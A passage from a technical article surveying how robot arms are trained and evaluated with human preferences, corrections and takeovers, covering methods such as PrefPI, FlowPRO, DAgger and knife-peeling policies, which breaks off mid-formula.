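Twenty rollouts are enough to detect a large difference and far too few for a small one. For a success rate *p* measured over *n* independent rollouts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

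$$
1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}
$$

When a robot succeeds about half the time, its measured success rate has a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points after 20 rollouts and 10 points after 100. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 rollouts per task to detect differences smaller than ten points. Telling a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 rollouts of each, according to *Physical AI* (2026).

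The 38-point lead in the average is far too big to be luck in the evaluation rollouts. The lead in folding shorts is less certain, because chance could easily produce the gap between 11 successes in 20 and the 6 in 20 from overall comparisons. Chance could also explain the differences among the four weaker methods' averages, so overall comparisons may be somewhat better or somewhat worse than cloning.

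The cube task slightly favors the method, because Torne and colleagues designed it to test whether an operator could steer the policy at run time. The other policies had no equivalent way to be told which bowl to use, and picking a bowl at random would be right one time in three. Without that task, Freeform Preference Learning averages 0.73, still well ahead of the next best method at 0.40.

Robotics evaluations typically use only 20 to 30 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). Measuring all twenty combinations of method and task to within ten points would have taken about 2,000 rollouts, more than twice as many as training took. Someone who only wants a working robot can skip the rival methods, but still has to test their chosen policy and retest it after each major update.

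A sequential test checks the results as they come in and stops once the difference is clear, which can save up to 32% of the trials, according to *Physical AI*. Simulated trials can replace some real ones, but *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports savings of at most a quarter, and none when the simulator's results are unrelated to the robot's. The rollouts collected for each new round of comparisons also give a rough success rate for the policy that produced them, without extra trials, but the final policy still needs its own test.

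### The demonstrations nobody recorded

The cloning baseline was trained only on the original demonstrations. Torne and colleagues did not give it extra demonstrations to match the time that the other methods spent on rollouts. If a demonstration takes about as long as a rollout and its reset, the time spent on the 128 toast rollouts could have produced 128 more demonstrations, raising the total from 148 to 276. For the table, the total would have risen from 100 to 370. Adding the successful rollouts to the cloning data was a partial substitute, but it could only add successes the robot had already achieved by itself.

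The original demonstrations were also deliberately mixed in quality and strategy. That suits a method that learns by comparing good and bad recordings, but plain cloning copies careless recordings as closely as careful ones. A team planning to rely on cloning would have asked its operators for clean, consistent demonstrations.

A few well-chosen demonstrations can make a large difference. In *RoboPocket* (2026), a policy for sorting blocks started from 100 demonstrations recorded in four rooms. Users then added 12 corrections in each room, without a robot there. The policy's score rose from 0.42 to 0.82 in one room and from 0.52 to 0.81 in another. Those corrections targeted the policy's weaknesses, so 12 ordinary demonstrations would probably have helped less. Sorting blocks is also easier than folding shorts. Still, gains this large from so few recordings make it hard to assume that cloning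 would have stayed at 0.31 with another hundred demonstrations.

Giving demonstrations is more physically demanding than making comparisons. Merker and colleagues compared their participants' workload ratings with those of another group, who had taught a robot by moving its arm by hand. The average rating for physical demand was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 and 24.2 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. But the people making comparisons were watching simulated clips, so no one had to put the coffee back between attempts. With Torne and colleagues' robot, someone had to lay out the shorts again after every rollout, successful or not.

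## An arm pushed beyond what it was shown

Better questions make each rollout more informative, but people can only compare behaviour the robot has already shown. Suppose an arm carries a cube about 10 cm above the table on its way to a plate, and its owner wants it to clear a box nearly twice that high. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap in small steps. The user picked the highest carries from each batch, and the arm trained on them and carried the cube a little higher in the next.

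They call the behaviour a policy can realistically produce its effective support. Formally, this is the set of rollouts *τ* whose probability density under the policy is at least some small threshold *ε*:

$$
\{\tau : p(\tau) \geq \varepsilon\}
$$

Behaviour outside this set may still be possible, but a batch of rollouts is unlikely to include it. The real arm's carrying height started at an average of 10.7 cm, with a standard deviation of about 2.9 cm. The average later rose to 19.8 cm. If the starting heights followed a bell curve, roughly one rollout in a thousand would have reached 19.8 cm, so a fixed set of 150 recordings of the starting policy would probably have contained none.

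### Pick the best, then exaggerate

Each round of the method goes like this:

1. The current policy performs a batch of rollouts, between 30 and 50 in most of the experiments.
2. The user picks the ones they like best. In practice, these are the top 40% of the successful rollouts.
3. The policy network trains in two modes. In the preferred mode it learns from the latest picks, and in the ordinary mode it learns from every successful rollout so far. A tag in the written instruction tells the network which mode to use.
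4. To plan a motion, the software runs both modes and exaggerates the difference between them. The resulting policy performs the next batch.

The exaggeration step is called classifier-free guidance and comes from image generators. The network plans a motion by starting from random noise and correcting it repeatedly. If *v* is the correction at one step, the software uses

$$
v = v_{\text{ordinary}} + w\,(v_{\text{preferred}} - v_{\text{ordinary}})
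$$

With a strength *w* of 1, the robot imitates the user's picks. Rho and colleagues used 5 for the large pretrained policy. In a simplified example, if the ordinary mode leads to a height of 10 cm and the preferred mode to 12 cm, a robot with a strength of 5 aims for 20 cm, which is higher than anything the user picked.

In three simulated tasks that called for new behaviour, imitating the picks without this exaggeration changed the robot's behaviour very little. Plain imitation worked well when the good behaviour was already common. Starting from policies that succeeded about half the time, imitating the successes did slightly better than PrefPI on two of three tasks.

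### Why picks can replace scores

PrefPI has no reward model, so the picks themselves must carry the user's ordering. To show that they do, Rho and colleagues assume that each rollout has a hidden value *u* to the user, who always picks the *m* best of *n*. A rollout makes the cut if at most *m* − 1 of the others beat it. If *F*(*u*) is the share of the policy's rollouts that are no better than this one, the chance of a pick is

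$$
g(u) = \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} \binom{n-1}{j}\,[1-F(u)]^{j}\,F(u)^{\,n-1-j}
$$

If the user picks two rollouts out of five, a median rollout (*F* = 0.5) has a 31% chance of being picked, and one at the bottom of the top tenth (*F* = 0.9) has a 95% chance. This chance never falls as a rollout's value rises, so the picks preserve the user's ordering without anyone scoring the rollouts.

In the idealised version of the method, guidance multiplies each rollout's probability by *g*(*u*) to the power *w*, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. As *w* increases, the average of *u* changes at a rate equal to the covariance of *u* and log *g*(*u*). Because log *g*(*u*) rises with *u*, this covariance can't be negative, so stronger guidance can't lower the average.

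The proof assumes that both modes reproduce their training distributions perfectly and that guidance acts on whole rollouts, though in practice guidance acts on short stretches of motion. It also assumes that the ordinary mode is the current policy, when in fact that mode learns from the successes of all rounds. More importantly, multiplying probabilities cannot create behaviour whose probability is zero. The arm can reach heights outside its training data only because the network extrapolates, and the proof does not show that it will extrapolate well.

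### Results on a real arm

Rho and colleagues tested the method on a WidowX, a small research arm, which had to put a red cube on a plate. The pretrained model π0.5 never succeeded at this task by itself, so they first trained it on 100 demonstrations. They then steered the resulting policy in three separate runs:

| Preference | Rollouts per round | Rounds | Total rollouts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
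| Carry higher | 50 | 3 | 150 | 10.7 to 19.8 cm |
| Finish faster | 30 | 5 | 150 | 19.8 to 10.8 seconds |
| Throw farther | 30 | about 14 | about 420 | about 4.5 times as far |

The arm still succeeded more than 90% of the time in most rounds, but the gains in height soon levelled off. Three more rounds (150 rollouts) added only 0.6 cm.

The motion time can only be estimated. In the speed run, 150 rollouts at an average of about 15 seconds would take 38 minutes. The height run would take about 50 minutes if each carry lasted as long as it did at the start. Together, the two runs would take roughly an hour and a half of motion. If someone needed 20 seconds to put the cube back after each rollout, the total would be a little over three hours, not counting the time to retrain the network between rounds.

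That is a modest requirement for changes this large, but the demonstrations had already taught the arm the task. The preferences were also easy to measure. In the simulated runs, a formula produced the ranking, using a measure such as the object's greatest height, and a designer could have used the same formula as a reward. The results therefore show how far picks can move a policy, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people could steer it by subtler qualities such as neatness.

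### What the new behaviour cost

Steering was less reliable in simulation. Within 320 rollouts, a simulated arm carried a bowl 65% higher, and within 200 it pushed a plate about twice as far in the preferred direction. In most of these experiments, the success rate stayed above 90% during the early rounds, which produced about half of the total change. Steering the arm further lowered the success rate by 20 to 30 percentage points. In another simulated task, where the arm had to take a larger detour on its way to an object, the success rate fell to about 30%.

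Failures also slow the learning, because the user picks only from successful rollouts. At 30% success, a batch of 50 contains 15 successes, and the top 40% of those is six rollouts. The robot still has to perform the other 44, including 35 failures that might involve dropped objects or collisions on real hardware.

The task with the worst losses also started from the least varied policy. Over 250 rollouts, the size of its detour had a standard deviation of about 1% of the average, compared with 27% for the carrying height on the real arm. When every rollout is nearly the same, the picked rollouts differ little from the rest, so guidance has little difference to amplify. The network has also not been trained on slightly different ways of succeeding.

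Rho and colleagues tested this explanation with two sets of 100 artificial demonstrations of carrying a bowl. Both were centred on a height of 15 cm, but one ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm and the other from 14 to 16 cm. The policy trained on the wider range reached about 24 cm and still succeeded more than 85% of the time. The policy trained on the narrower range reached about 20 cm, and its success rate fell to roughly 50%. Asking demonstrators to vary their movements therefore looks like an easy way to make later rollouts safer and more useful.

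FDPP, a rival method, needed about twice as many rollouts (*N* in the cost formula) but the same amount of human judging. In each round it fitted a reward model to 50 judged rollouts, then collected 50 unjudged ones for online reinforcement learning. FDPP did worse than PrefPI on two of the three tasks that required new behaviour. On the detour task, however, it produced a larger detour and succeeded more often, so the extra practice may help when the starting policy is too narrow for guidance to work well.

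### When a fixed set of comparisons is enough

Theorists describe how well a set of recordings represents a desired policy in terms of coverage. One common measure is the largest ratio between how often the desired policy would produce a rollout and how often that rollout occurs in the recordings:

$$
C = \max_{\tau} \frac{p_{\text{target}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{recorded}}(\tau)}
$$

A value near 1 means the recordings look like the target. If a policy always carried the cube above 19.8 cm and the recordings showed this once in a thousand times, *C* would be at least 1,000. If they never showed it, *C* would be infinite.

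Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a fixed set of comparisons is enough when it covers the target policy. It need not cover everything else the robot could do. With *M* comparisons, their method falls short of the target by at most an amount proportional to

$$
\kappa\sqrt{\frac{C\,L}{M}}
$$

Here *L* measures the size of the family of reward functions the method has to consider, and *κ* grows when people's answers give little information about the size of the difference between two rollouts. The theorem assumes that a bounded reward function in this family explains people's choices and that the robot's dynamics are known. If the dynamics are unknown, the recordings must cover them well enough to learn them too. The method considers every reward function that fits the answers reasonably well and chooses the policy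 that does best under the least favourable one. This makes it avoid behaviour that only might be good, but the exact calculation is generally too hard to run.

Zhan and colleagues also proved that the dependence on *C* is unavoidable in the worst case. Covering each step separately may not be enough. If the recordings independently match the right action half the time at each of ten steps, only one in 1,024 contains the whole correct sequence.

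Step-by-step coverage can be enough under stronger assumptions, as Ren and Xie (2026) showed in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*. In their setting, the same policy produces both rollouts in every pair, the total value is a sum of rewards for individual steps, and the models can represent those rewards and their long-term consequences. The shortfall is then proportional to

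$$
H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}}{M}}
$$

where *H* is the number of steps and *C*<sub>step</sub> is the coverage of individual situations and actions. Leaving aside constants that depend on how people answer, a task twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons to reach the same fraction of the maximum score.

A sum of rewards suits a task where partial success counts better than one where a single failed stage ruins the result. For recordings labelled only with whether every stage succeeded, Ren and Xie constructed cases in which the number needed grows exponentially with the number of stages, even with good step-by-step coverage. By their bound, keeping the expected shortfall in success probability below one in eight could take more than 260,000 recordings for a 20-stage task. Nearly every recording is a failure, and the label doesn't show which stage went wrong. Asking about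 each stage separately, as Torne and colleagues did for each fold of the shorts, avoids this particular problem.

### What new rollouts add

Fresh rollouts change the coverage itself. If an update moves the policy closer to the target, the next batch contains more of the relevant behaviour, and the comparisons become more informative. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, proved this for a simplified language model. To learn the target policy to within an error *ε*, a method that relies on a fixed set of comparisons needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of

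$$
\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}
$$

comparisons. With fresh batches from each updated policy, the number is on the order of

$$
\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)
$$

where *R* limits how far the target can be from the starting policy, and *C* is a related measure of coverage.

With *C* = 1,000, *R* = 7 and *ε* = 0.1, and leaving out constants, the fixed set needs about 100,000 comparisons and the fresh batches about 5,000. Poor coverage multiplies the total number of comparisons needed for precision with the fixed set, but with fresh batches it mainly increases the number needed early on. The result requires batches large enough to overcome the poor initial coverage, answers that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and a policy with a simple mathematical form. These conditions are too far from a robot arm for the numbers to apply, but PrefPI's progress in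 height follows the same logic.

New rollouts can help even if nobody judges them. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of training language models on a fixed set of comparisons. Methods such as DPO train the policy directly on the comparisons and collect no rollouts. The comparisons must then cover everything any allowed policy might do, because otherwise a policy can fit them all and still produce responses that nobody judged. With reinforcement learning on a reward model, they need to cover only what policies near the starting one might do, provided that the model's scores are bounded and are accurate on the recorded responses. This method uses rollouts of the current policy to measure and penalise its drift from the starting policy. A robot would have to perform these unjudged rollouts as well.

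Repeatedly running the current policy does not guarantee finding better actions. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) constructs a choice between two actions in which the starting policy almost never takes the better one. The usual procedure samples from the current policy, collects a preference and updates. It can miss the better action for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with 1/*β*, where *β* sets how strongly training ties the policy to its starting point. At *β* = 0.01, the bound is about 134,000 rounds.

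Their remedy adds a bonus for trying responses the policy would otherwise neglect. The number of rounds then depends on how well the best possible set of recordings could cover the allowed policies, however poor the starting policy is. The proof requires that the same actions from the same start always lead to the same result, which is true of text generation but not of a gripper handling a slippery cube. PrefPI has neither the bonus nor the guarantee. Its poor results from a narrow starting policy illustrate that guidance needs some variety in the starting behavior.

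Old comparisons can also mislead if the people who made them judged badly. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues therefore combine a possibly biased set of recorded preferences with deliberate online exploration.

### The most informative rollouts have no safety record

When coverage is poor, the most informative rollouts are those in which the robot does something nobody has seen it do before, so nobody knows how safe they are. A hundred uneventful carries at 10 cm give little evidence about the safety of carries at 20 cm, and PrefPI is designed to leave the familiar range as quickly as possible.

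The preferred behaviour may itself be more dangerous. If the WidowX follows the same path in 10.8 seconds instead of 19.8, its average speed rises by a factor of 1.8, and a collision involves more than three times the energy. In the throwing run, a towel in the landing area absorbed the impact. A cube is fairly safe to throw, but the same training loop with a glass or a kitchen knife would need far more protection than a towel.

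*PrioriTouch* (2025) deals with this problem on a robot that touches people along its whole arm. The robot must learn how each person wants its objectives ranked, and raising one objective can increase the force on another part of the body. After a complaint, the robot retracts to a safe position, tests new rankings in a digital twin (a simulation set to the same situation), and returns to the person only with the result. This keeps the riskiest trials off the person's body, as long as the simulated forces resemble the real ones.

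If the trials have to happen on hardware, the designer must decide how much novelty to allow. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (2021), people label actions as safe or unsafe, and the algorithm steers away from the unsafe ones but doesn't guarantee that it will avoid them all. This is reasonable there because the controllers already account for safety, so an action labeled unsafe is undesirable rather than catastrophic. Stricter algorithms guarantee that the robot never tries an unsafe action, but they can be so cautious that it learns little.

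Keeping a limit on speed or force after training avoids some of this conflict, because the policy then can't act on mistaken predictions about behaviour that people never saw.

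## Operators who stop the robot and show the correction

A force limit can soften a collision, but it can't detect that the robot is about to press a plug into the rim of a socket. Someone watching can often see this coming, stop the arm and show it the right motion. In *FlowPRO*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned such interruptions into comparisons. Their two-armed robot had four tasks: pushing two cosmetics containers into a tight holder, capping a pen in mid-air, plugging a USB lamp into a power strip held by the other arm, and packing a pen into a fabric pencil case, which meant working the zip twice.

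Operators first recorded between 298 and 773 demonstrations of each task, 1,760 in all, and the policy learned to copy them. Three rounds of corrections followed.

### From a mistake to a pair

Each correction goes like this:

1. The current policy runs while an operator watches.
2. When the operator sees a mistake, they stop the robot and choose how far to rewind it. The arms return to where they were just before the mistake began.
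3. A headset shows the operator the camera image from that moment, and the operator puts the objects back to match it.
4. The operator steers the arms through the correct motion from there.

When an operator stops the robot and shows the correction, this produces two recordings with the same starting point, one of the robot's mistake and one of the correction. Nobody needs to compare them afterwards, because the operator has already shown a preference by taking over.

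The robot's bad path and the operator's correction soon separate, so most moments on the bad path have no good action to compare with the robot's. Software supplies one by generating a smooth path from each of these moments that rejoins the operator's correction within one second of motion. It skips the last second of the bad path, where the arm may already be touching something, because a generated path from there could pass through the socket wall.

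### Why copying can also need the learner's mistakes

The simplest way to use the corrections is to add them to the demonstrations and train the policy to imitate both. This addresses the way small errors accumulate in behaviour cloning, where each error takes the policy further from the demonstrations and makes another more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on this effect that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability *ε* in situations like those in the demonstrations, and the task lasts *T* steps. In the worst case, one error leaves the policy lost for the rest of the task. Each of the *T* steps then has a chance *ε* of spoiling up to *T* steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

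$$
T^2\varepsilon
$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner acts, an expert gives the right action for every situation it reached, and the learner retrains on all the answers collected so far. After enough rounds, the expected cost of its errors is at most roughly

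$$
u\,T\varepsilon
$$

where *ε* is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong step can add to the cost of the remaining task. The guarantee also requires a training procedure whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy for all the data.

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a task of 100 steps, the bound for cloning is 10 wrong steps. If the robot can always recover from an error within five steps, the bound for DAgger is 0.5. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the two bounds to 40 and 1. These are worst cases, and a cloned policy will often do much better.

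If one wrong step can ruin the rest of the task, as when a glass slips out of the gripper, *u* is as large as *T* and DAgger's advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case any algorithm's error grows at least with the square of task length, even if the algorithm can query the expert during its rollouts.

Errors may grow faster on robot arms than the cloning bound suggests. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), when actions are continuous, such as the position of a gripper, the errors of standard cloning methods can grow exponentially with task length, and longer demonstrations do not help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two partial remedies that don't rely on corrections: committing to short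 sequences of actions and adding some exploration while recording the data. FlowPRO's policy already plans a second of motion at a time.

The original DAgger is also hard on the expert, who must give the right action for every situation without controlling the robot. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning from Interventions* that people working this way respond late and then over-correct. A variant called HG-DAgger lets the person take over when they choose and trains the robot only on what they do while in control. Spencer and colleagues also trained on the stretches without a takeover, treating them as evidence that the robot was doing well enough. Their system learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of expert driving.

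### Learning from both halves of the pair

DAgger discards the recording of the robot's mistake. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023 for training language models, uses both recordings and needs no separate reward model. It compares the policy in training, *π*, with a frozen earlier copy, *π*<sub>ref</sub>, and scores each action *a* by how much more likely it has become:

$$
r(a) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}
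$$

Here *β* sets the scale. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the preferred action scores well above the rejected one. With *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), the penalty it minimises is

$$
-\ln \sigma\big(r(a_{\text{good}}) - r(a_{\text{bad}})\big)
$$

DPO's penalty depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it can fall even as the good action becomes less likely. Suppose *β* is 1 and training makes the good action 10 times less likely and the bad one 1,000 times less likely. The scores are then −2.3 and −6.9, and the difference of 4.6 cuts the penalty from 0.69 to 0.01. By DPO's measure the policy has improved greatly, yet it has become much less likely to do what the operator showed it. The lost probability has gone to motions that a robot will carry out even though nobody demonstrated or judged them.

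Wu and colleagues add a second penalty for each of the two actions, which is smallest when the action's score is zero:

$$
-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln\sigma(r) + \ln\sigma(-r)\big]
$$

In the example, the sum of these penalties rises from 1.39 to 4.70, which far outweighs the 0.68 that DPO saves. The policy can still learn to prefer one action to the other, but it can no longer do so by abandoning both. A third part of the objective makes the policy copy the correction directly. (The policy builds its motions out of random noise and can't easily report their probabilities, so the method substitutes the network's error in reproducing each motion.)

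After one round of training with plain DPO, the robot succeeded at the container task in 13% of tests with the containers in familiar positions and 5% with them in unfamiliar ones. The full method reached 94% and 91%. Copying the corrections without using the mistakes gave 90% and 75%, so using the mistakes helped mainly when the containers started in unfamiliar positions.

### What 487 corrections bought

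Over three rounds, operators recorded 100 pairs for the containers, 161 for the pen cap, 90 for the USB plug and 136 for the pencil case. Wu and colleagues compared five ways of using such corrections. Their DAgger retrained on the demonstrations and corrections mixed together, and a second version drew most of each training batch from the corrections. A third method labelled motions as good or bad and asked for good ones at run time, much as PrefPI does with its tags. A fourth compared whole recordings where FlowPRO compares moments. These are the success rates, in per cent, for policies that started from π0.5:

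| Method | Containers | Pen cap | USB plug | Pencil case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 86 | 86 | 82 | 85 | 84.8 |
| DAgger, mostly corrections | 93 | 92 | 89 | 87 | 90.3 |
| Good and bad labels | 92 | 94 | 93 | 88 | 91.8 |
| Whole-recording preferences | 95 | 93 | 91 | 90 | 92.3 |
| FlowPRO | 99 | 99 | 95 | 93 | 96.5 |

FlowPRO beats ordinary DAgger by almost 12 points, but 5.5 of those points can be gained without preferences by giving the corrections more weight. The extra weight helps because, with 773 container demonstrations and only 100 corrections, ordinary DAgger rarely trains on the situations where the policy fails. The remaining 6 points cut the failure rate from about 10% to 3.5%. FlowPRO also finished the container task in 17 seconds, compared with 30 for DAgger.

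The results for the five methods don't show what the operators could have achieved by recording more demonstrations in the same time. Some evidence comes from simulation, where Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, compared their method of learning from takeovers with cloning on an equal number of demonstrations. The takeovers helped more, because the gains from extra demonstrations were shrinking.

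The FlowPRO paper does not report operator hours or the number of rollouts that operators watched, which could be large. Corrections take more rollouts to collect as the robot improves. If one rollout in ten needs a correction, 30 corrections take about 300 rollouts, or roughly two hours of motion at 25 seconds each. Operators can shorten this by starting the robot in positions where it tends to fail. Testing took longer than this estimate for collecting corrections. At 100 rollouts for each combination of method, task and starting model, it required 4,000 rollouts, or about 36 hours of motion at the average times reported.

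### Pairs without a rewind

After a robot knocks over a cup, someone has to put the cup back before the robot can try again from the same point. Xia and colleagues cite this as one reason matched pairs are hard to collect on hardware. In FlowPRO, a person restores the scene to produce each pair, which is easier with a rigid container than with a half-open fabric case. About 56% of the operators who rated the system agreed that resetting was quick and took little effort. Agreement was around 80% or higher on each of the other four questions, including whether the work was physically effortless.

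Xia and colleagues avoid the problem by not using pairs. When a person takes over, their software marks the robot's last ten actions as bad and the person's actions as good. Training then makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, without requiring both to start from the same situation. They tested this on a real arm that had to fit a square piece over a stick, using 100 demonstrations and 20 rollouts with takeovers. Success rose from 65% to 85%, while DAgger stayed at 65%. With 20 tests each, the difference is 17 successes against 13, which could be luck. When three more sets of tests are included, with a moved stick, a new tablecloth or a different colour of stick, the totals are 45 successes in 80 against 25 in 80, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

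*PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also gets matched pairs, without rewinding anything. At each point of a takeover, the policy generates the motion it would have made in that situation. The robot never performs this motion, so the motion can't damage anything. The software treats the person's motion as the better one and trains a scoring network on the pairs. The network then steers the unchanged policy at run time.

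On four kinds of plug, 50 rollouts with takeovers per task raised average success from 69% to 90.5%. The person was in control for only two to five seconds of each rollout, or at most about four minutes per task. The first ten rollouts gave almost half of the gain. As with FlowPRO, much of the gain came from copying, since cloning the same takeovers reached 84.5%. The method also assumes that the person's motion is always better than what the robot would have done, which nobody can check because the takeover prevents the robot from continuing. Tang and colleagues limit this risk by comparing only a third of a second of motion at a time.

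### Practice between corrections

A robot that only copies corrections can't become better than the person who gives them, but reinforcement learning can take it further. Human takeovers may shorten the practice enough for real hardware. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes VLAC, a model that looks at two camera images and estimates how far the task has advanced between them. The robot receives this estimate as a reward at every step. After about 100 demonstrations per task, policies trained with PPO on these rewards improved from about 30% success to about 90% within 200 rollouts, on tasks such as scooping rice and unfolding a mat.

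In *VLRLA*, the same algorithm needed far more rollouts, 25,600 per task in simulation. The frequent rewards and a policy that already worked some of the time probably explain much of the difference. A rollout in the bowl task lasted about 23 seconds, so 200 would take about 77 minutes.

Zhai and colleagues estimate that human help made learning about 50% more efficient. Operators added demonstrations for situations where the policy was weak, put the robot back in places where it often failed, and guided it to a solution when it couldn't find one. They also kept policies from deteriorating beyond recovery, which could happen after too long without a success. With demonstrations added during training, the robots succeeded in 39 of 40 final tests across the four tasks, compared with 35 of 40 without help, but there were too few tests to show how much the help improved the finished policies.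 Zhai and colleagues call intervention "more of an art than a science" and list its dependence on the individual operator as a limitation.

In VLAC, human help consisted mostly of extra demonstrations and better starting points. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses takeovers as preferences during practice. At each step of a takeover, the system records the person's action as preferred and the policy's proposed action as rejected. A second network sets the weight of these preferences in each situation, lowering it once the policy's own action looks as good as the person's. The arm also earns a reward whenever an image classifier detects success.

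These are the success rates of the finished policies, working without help:

| Task | HG-DAgger | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 64% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 26% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 12% | 68% |

The practice was essential. On the bell task, the version that learned only from preferences, without the task reward, succeeded 34% of the time. But the reward alone was not enough either. A policy trained without the preferences tended to rush at the bell from the side, which could tip it over, whereas operators had guided the arm to press from above. Mo and colleagues found that longer tasks remained difficult.

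### The cost of continuous watching

A takeover lowers both the chance of damage, *p*, and the average damage, *D*, in the cost formula from the first section, because the robot doesn't have to finish a bad attempt for people to learn from it. But somebody has to watch every rollout as it happens, whereas a judge can watch recordings later, pause them, or share them among colleagues.

Continuous watching may add little to labour costs if an attendant must be there anyway to reset the scene, as with SPEAR's drawer. But it means the robot can't practise alone, and it makes it harder for several robots to share an attendant, although robots in a fleet can alert a remote operator when they need help.

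Watching is also tiring. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, point out that supervisors must watch all of training, predict what the learner will do next and react at once. An arm moving at 20 cm per second covers 10 cm in the half second a person might take to respond. As the robot improves, the job gets duller, but the supervisor still can't safely look away. Lapses in a monitor's attention can be fatal, as a crash during a self-driving test has shown.

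Cai and colleagues make it easier to guess what the learner will do by drawing its predicted path for the next second on the screen. In a driving simulator, people using this display trained a policy that completed 76% of its test drives after 12 minutes, and they controlled the car for 29% of the training steps. With the best competing method, people controlled the car for 49% of the steps and the policy completed 46% of its drives. But the method also trains on the predicted path, so the gains can't all be attributed to the display. The results also come only from simulation, and a car's path over the next second is easier to predict than what a plug will do when it touches a socket.

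Early takeovers also have a drawback, because the learner never reaches the dangerous situation and so has no recording of what to do there. Cai and colleagues therefore assume that the person would have preferred the same correction at each of the next few predicted positions. This worked best over four steps, or 0.4 seconds, because further ahead the correction no longer fitted the situation.

Unlike a judge, the operator must also be able to do the task. A FlowPRO operator has to seat a USB plug by remote control, to within a fraction of a millimetre. Mo and colleagues tested less demanding help, where the operator only moved the arm away from danger. With this help, the sandbag policy succeeded 52% of the time, down from 68% with precise guidance. A competing method that copied the takeovers more closely fell from 66% to 30%. Rough help can therefore still be used in preference training,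 though the policy succeeds less often.

Even a skilled and attentive operator can't undo every mistake. Rewinding returns the arm to an earlier pose, and a person can put a container back beside its holder, but neither step repairs a key that has snapped in a lock.

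## Peeling with a knife without letting the learner practise

Peeling can't be undone, so nobody can show a robot a better stroke on a strip it has already peeled. *How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of a person peeling by remote control to train a robot arm to peel cucumbers, apples and potatoes. The learner never practised on produce and touched it only in tests. The arm holds a knife in a custom mount and has two cameras near the blade and a force sensor.

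### Why practice is unattractive here

A peeling knife has to stay pressed against a curved surface throughout the stroke. It slips off if it presses too lightly and cuts into the potato's flesh if it presses too hard. An untrained policy would probably make both mistakes constantly, and someone would have to stand near the knife to change the potatoes.

Each attempt also uses up produce. Lin and colleagues got about six strokes from each potato. At that rate, the 364 rollouts that SPEAR's arm needed to open a drawer would take about 60 potatoes, and the 25,600 simulated rollouts per task in *VLRLA* would take more than 4,000.

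Training in simulation would avoid using up potatoes, but cutting is hard to simulate because food deforms, sticks to the blade and splits. In *DexNinja*, Lou, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to cut food in half and tested it on 100 real cuts for each set of training data. It succeeded 34% of the time when trained only in simulation, 31% when trained only on a few real demonstrations, and 50% when trained on both. They traced 17 of the 50 failures after combined training to food behaving differently from the simulation, for example by squashing under the blade instead of splitting.

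Simulated cutting can still be useful. In *Towards Automated Chicken Deboning via Learning-based Dynamically-Adaptive 6-DoF Multi-Material Cutting* (2025), a policy trained in a custom simulator cut real chicken shoulders considerably better than a fixed knife path did. Peeling is probably harder to simulate than deboning, because the blade has to follow the thin, variable boundary between skin and flesh.

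### Copy first, then correct

In the first stage, operators recorded 50 strokes on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes, and a network learned to copy them. This is ordinary behaviour cloning, with force readings added to the camera images. On potatoes, which needed the most data, the policy succeeded in 10% of tests when trained on 40 strokes, 60% with 100 and 80% with 200.

The second stage uses the same recordings again:

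1. An expert rates the demonstrations.
2. A reward model learns to predict the rating of each moment from the situation and the operator's action.
3. The cloned policy is frozen, and a small second network learns to add a correction to each of its actions.

The correction should close the gap between what the cloned policy would do and what the operator did, above all at the moments with high ratings. Each moment *t* has a score *r*, and its weight in training is

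$$
w_t = \frac{e^{\beta r_t}}{\text{average of } e^{\beta r}}
$$

The weight grows exponentially with the score, and is divided by the average over all recorded moments so that the average weight is 1. The constant *β* sets how strongly training favours the good moments. Every moment would count equally if *β* were 0, while a moment with the top score of 1 would count 7.4 times as much as one with a score of 0 if *β* were 2.

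If the operator's action is *a*, the cloned policy's action is *b* and the correction is *c*, training minimises the average of

$$
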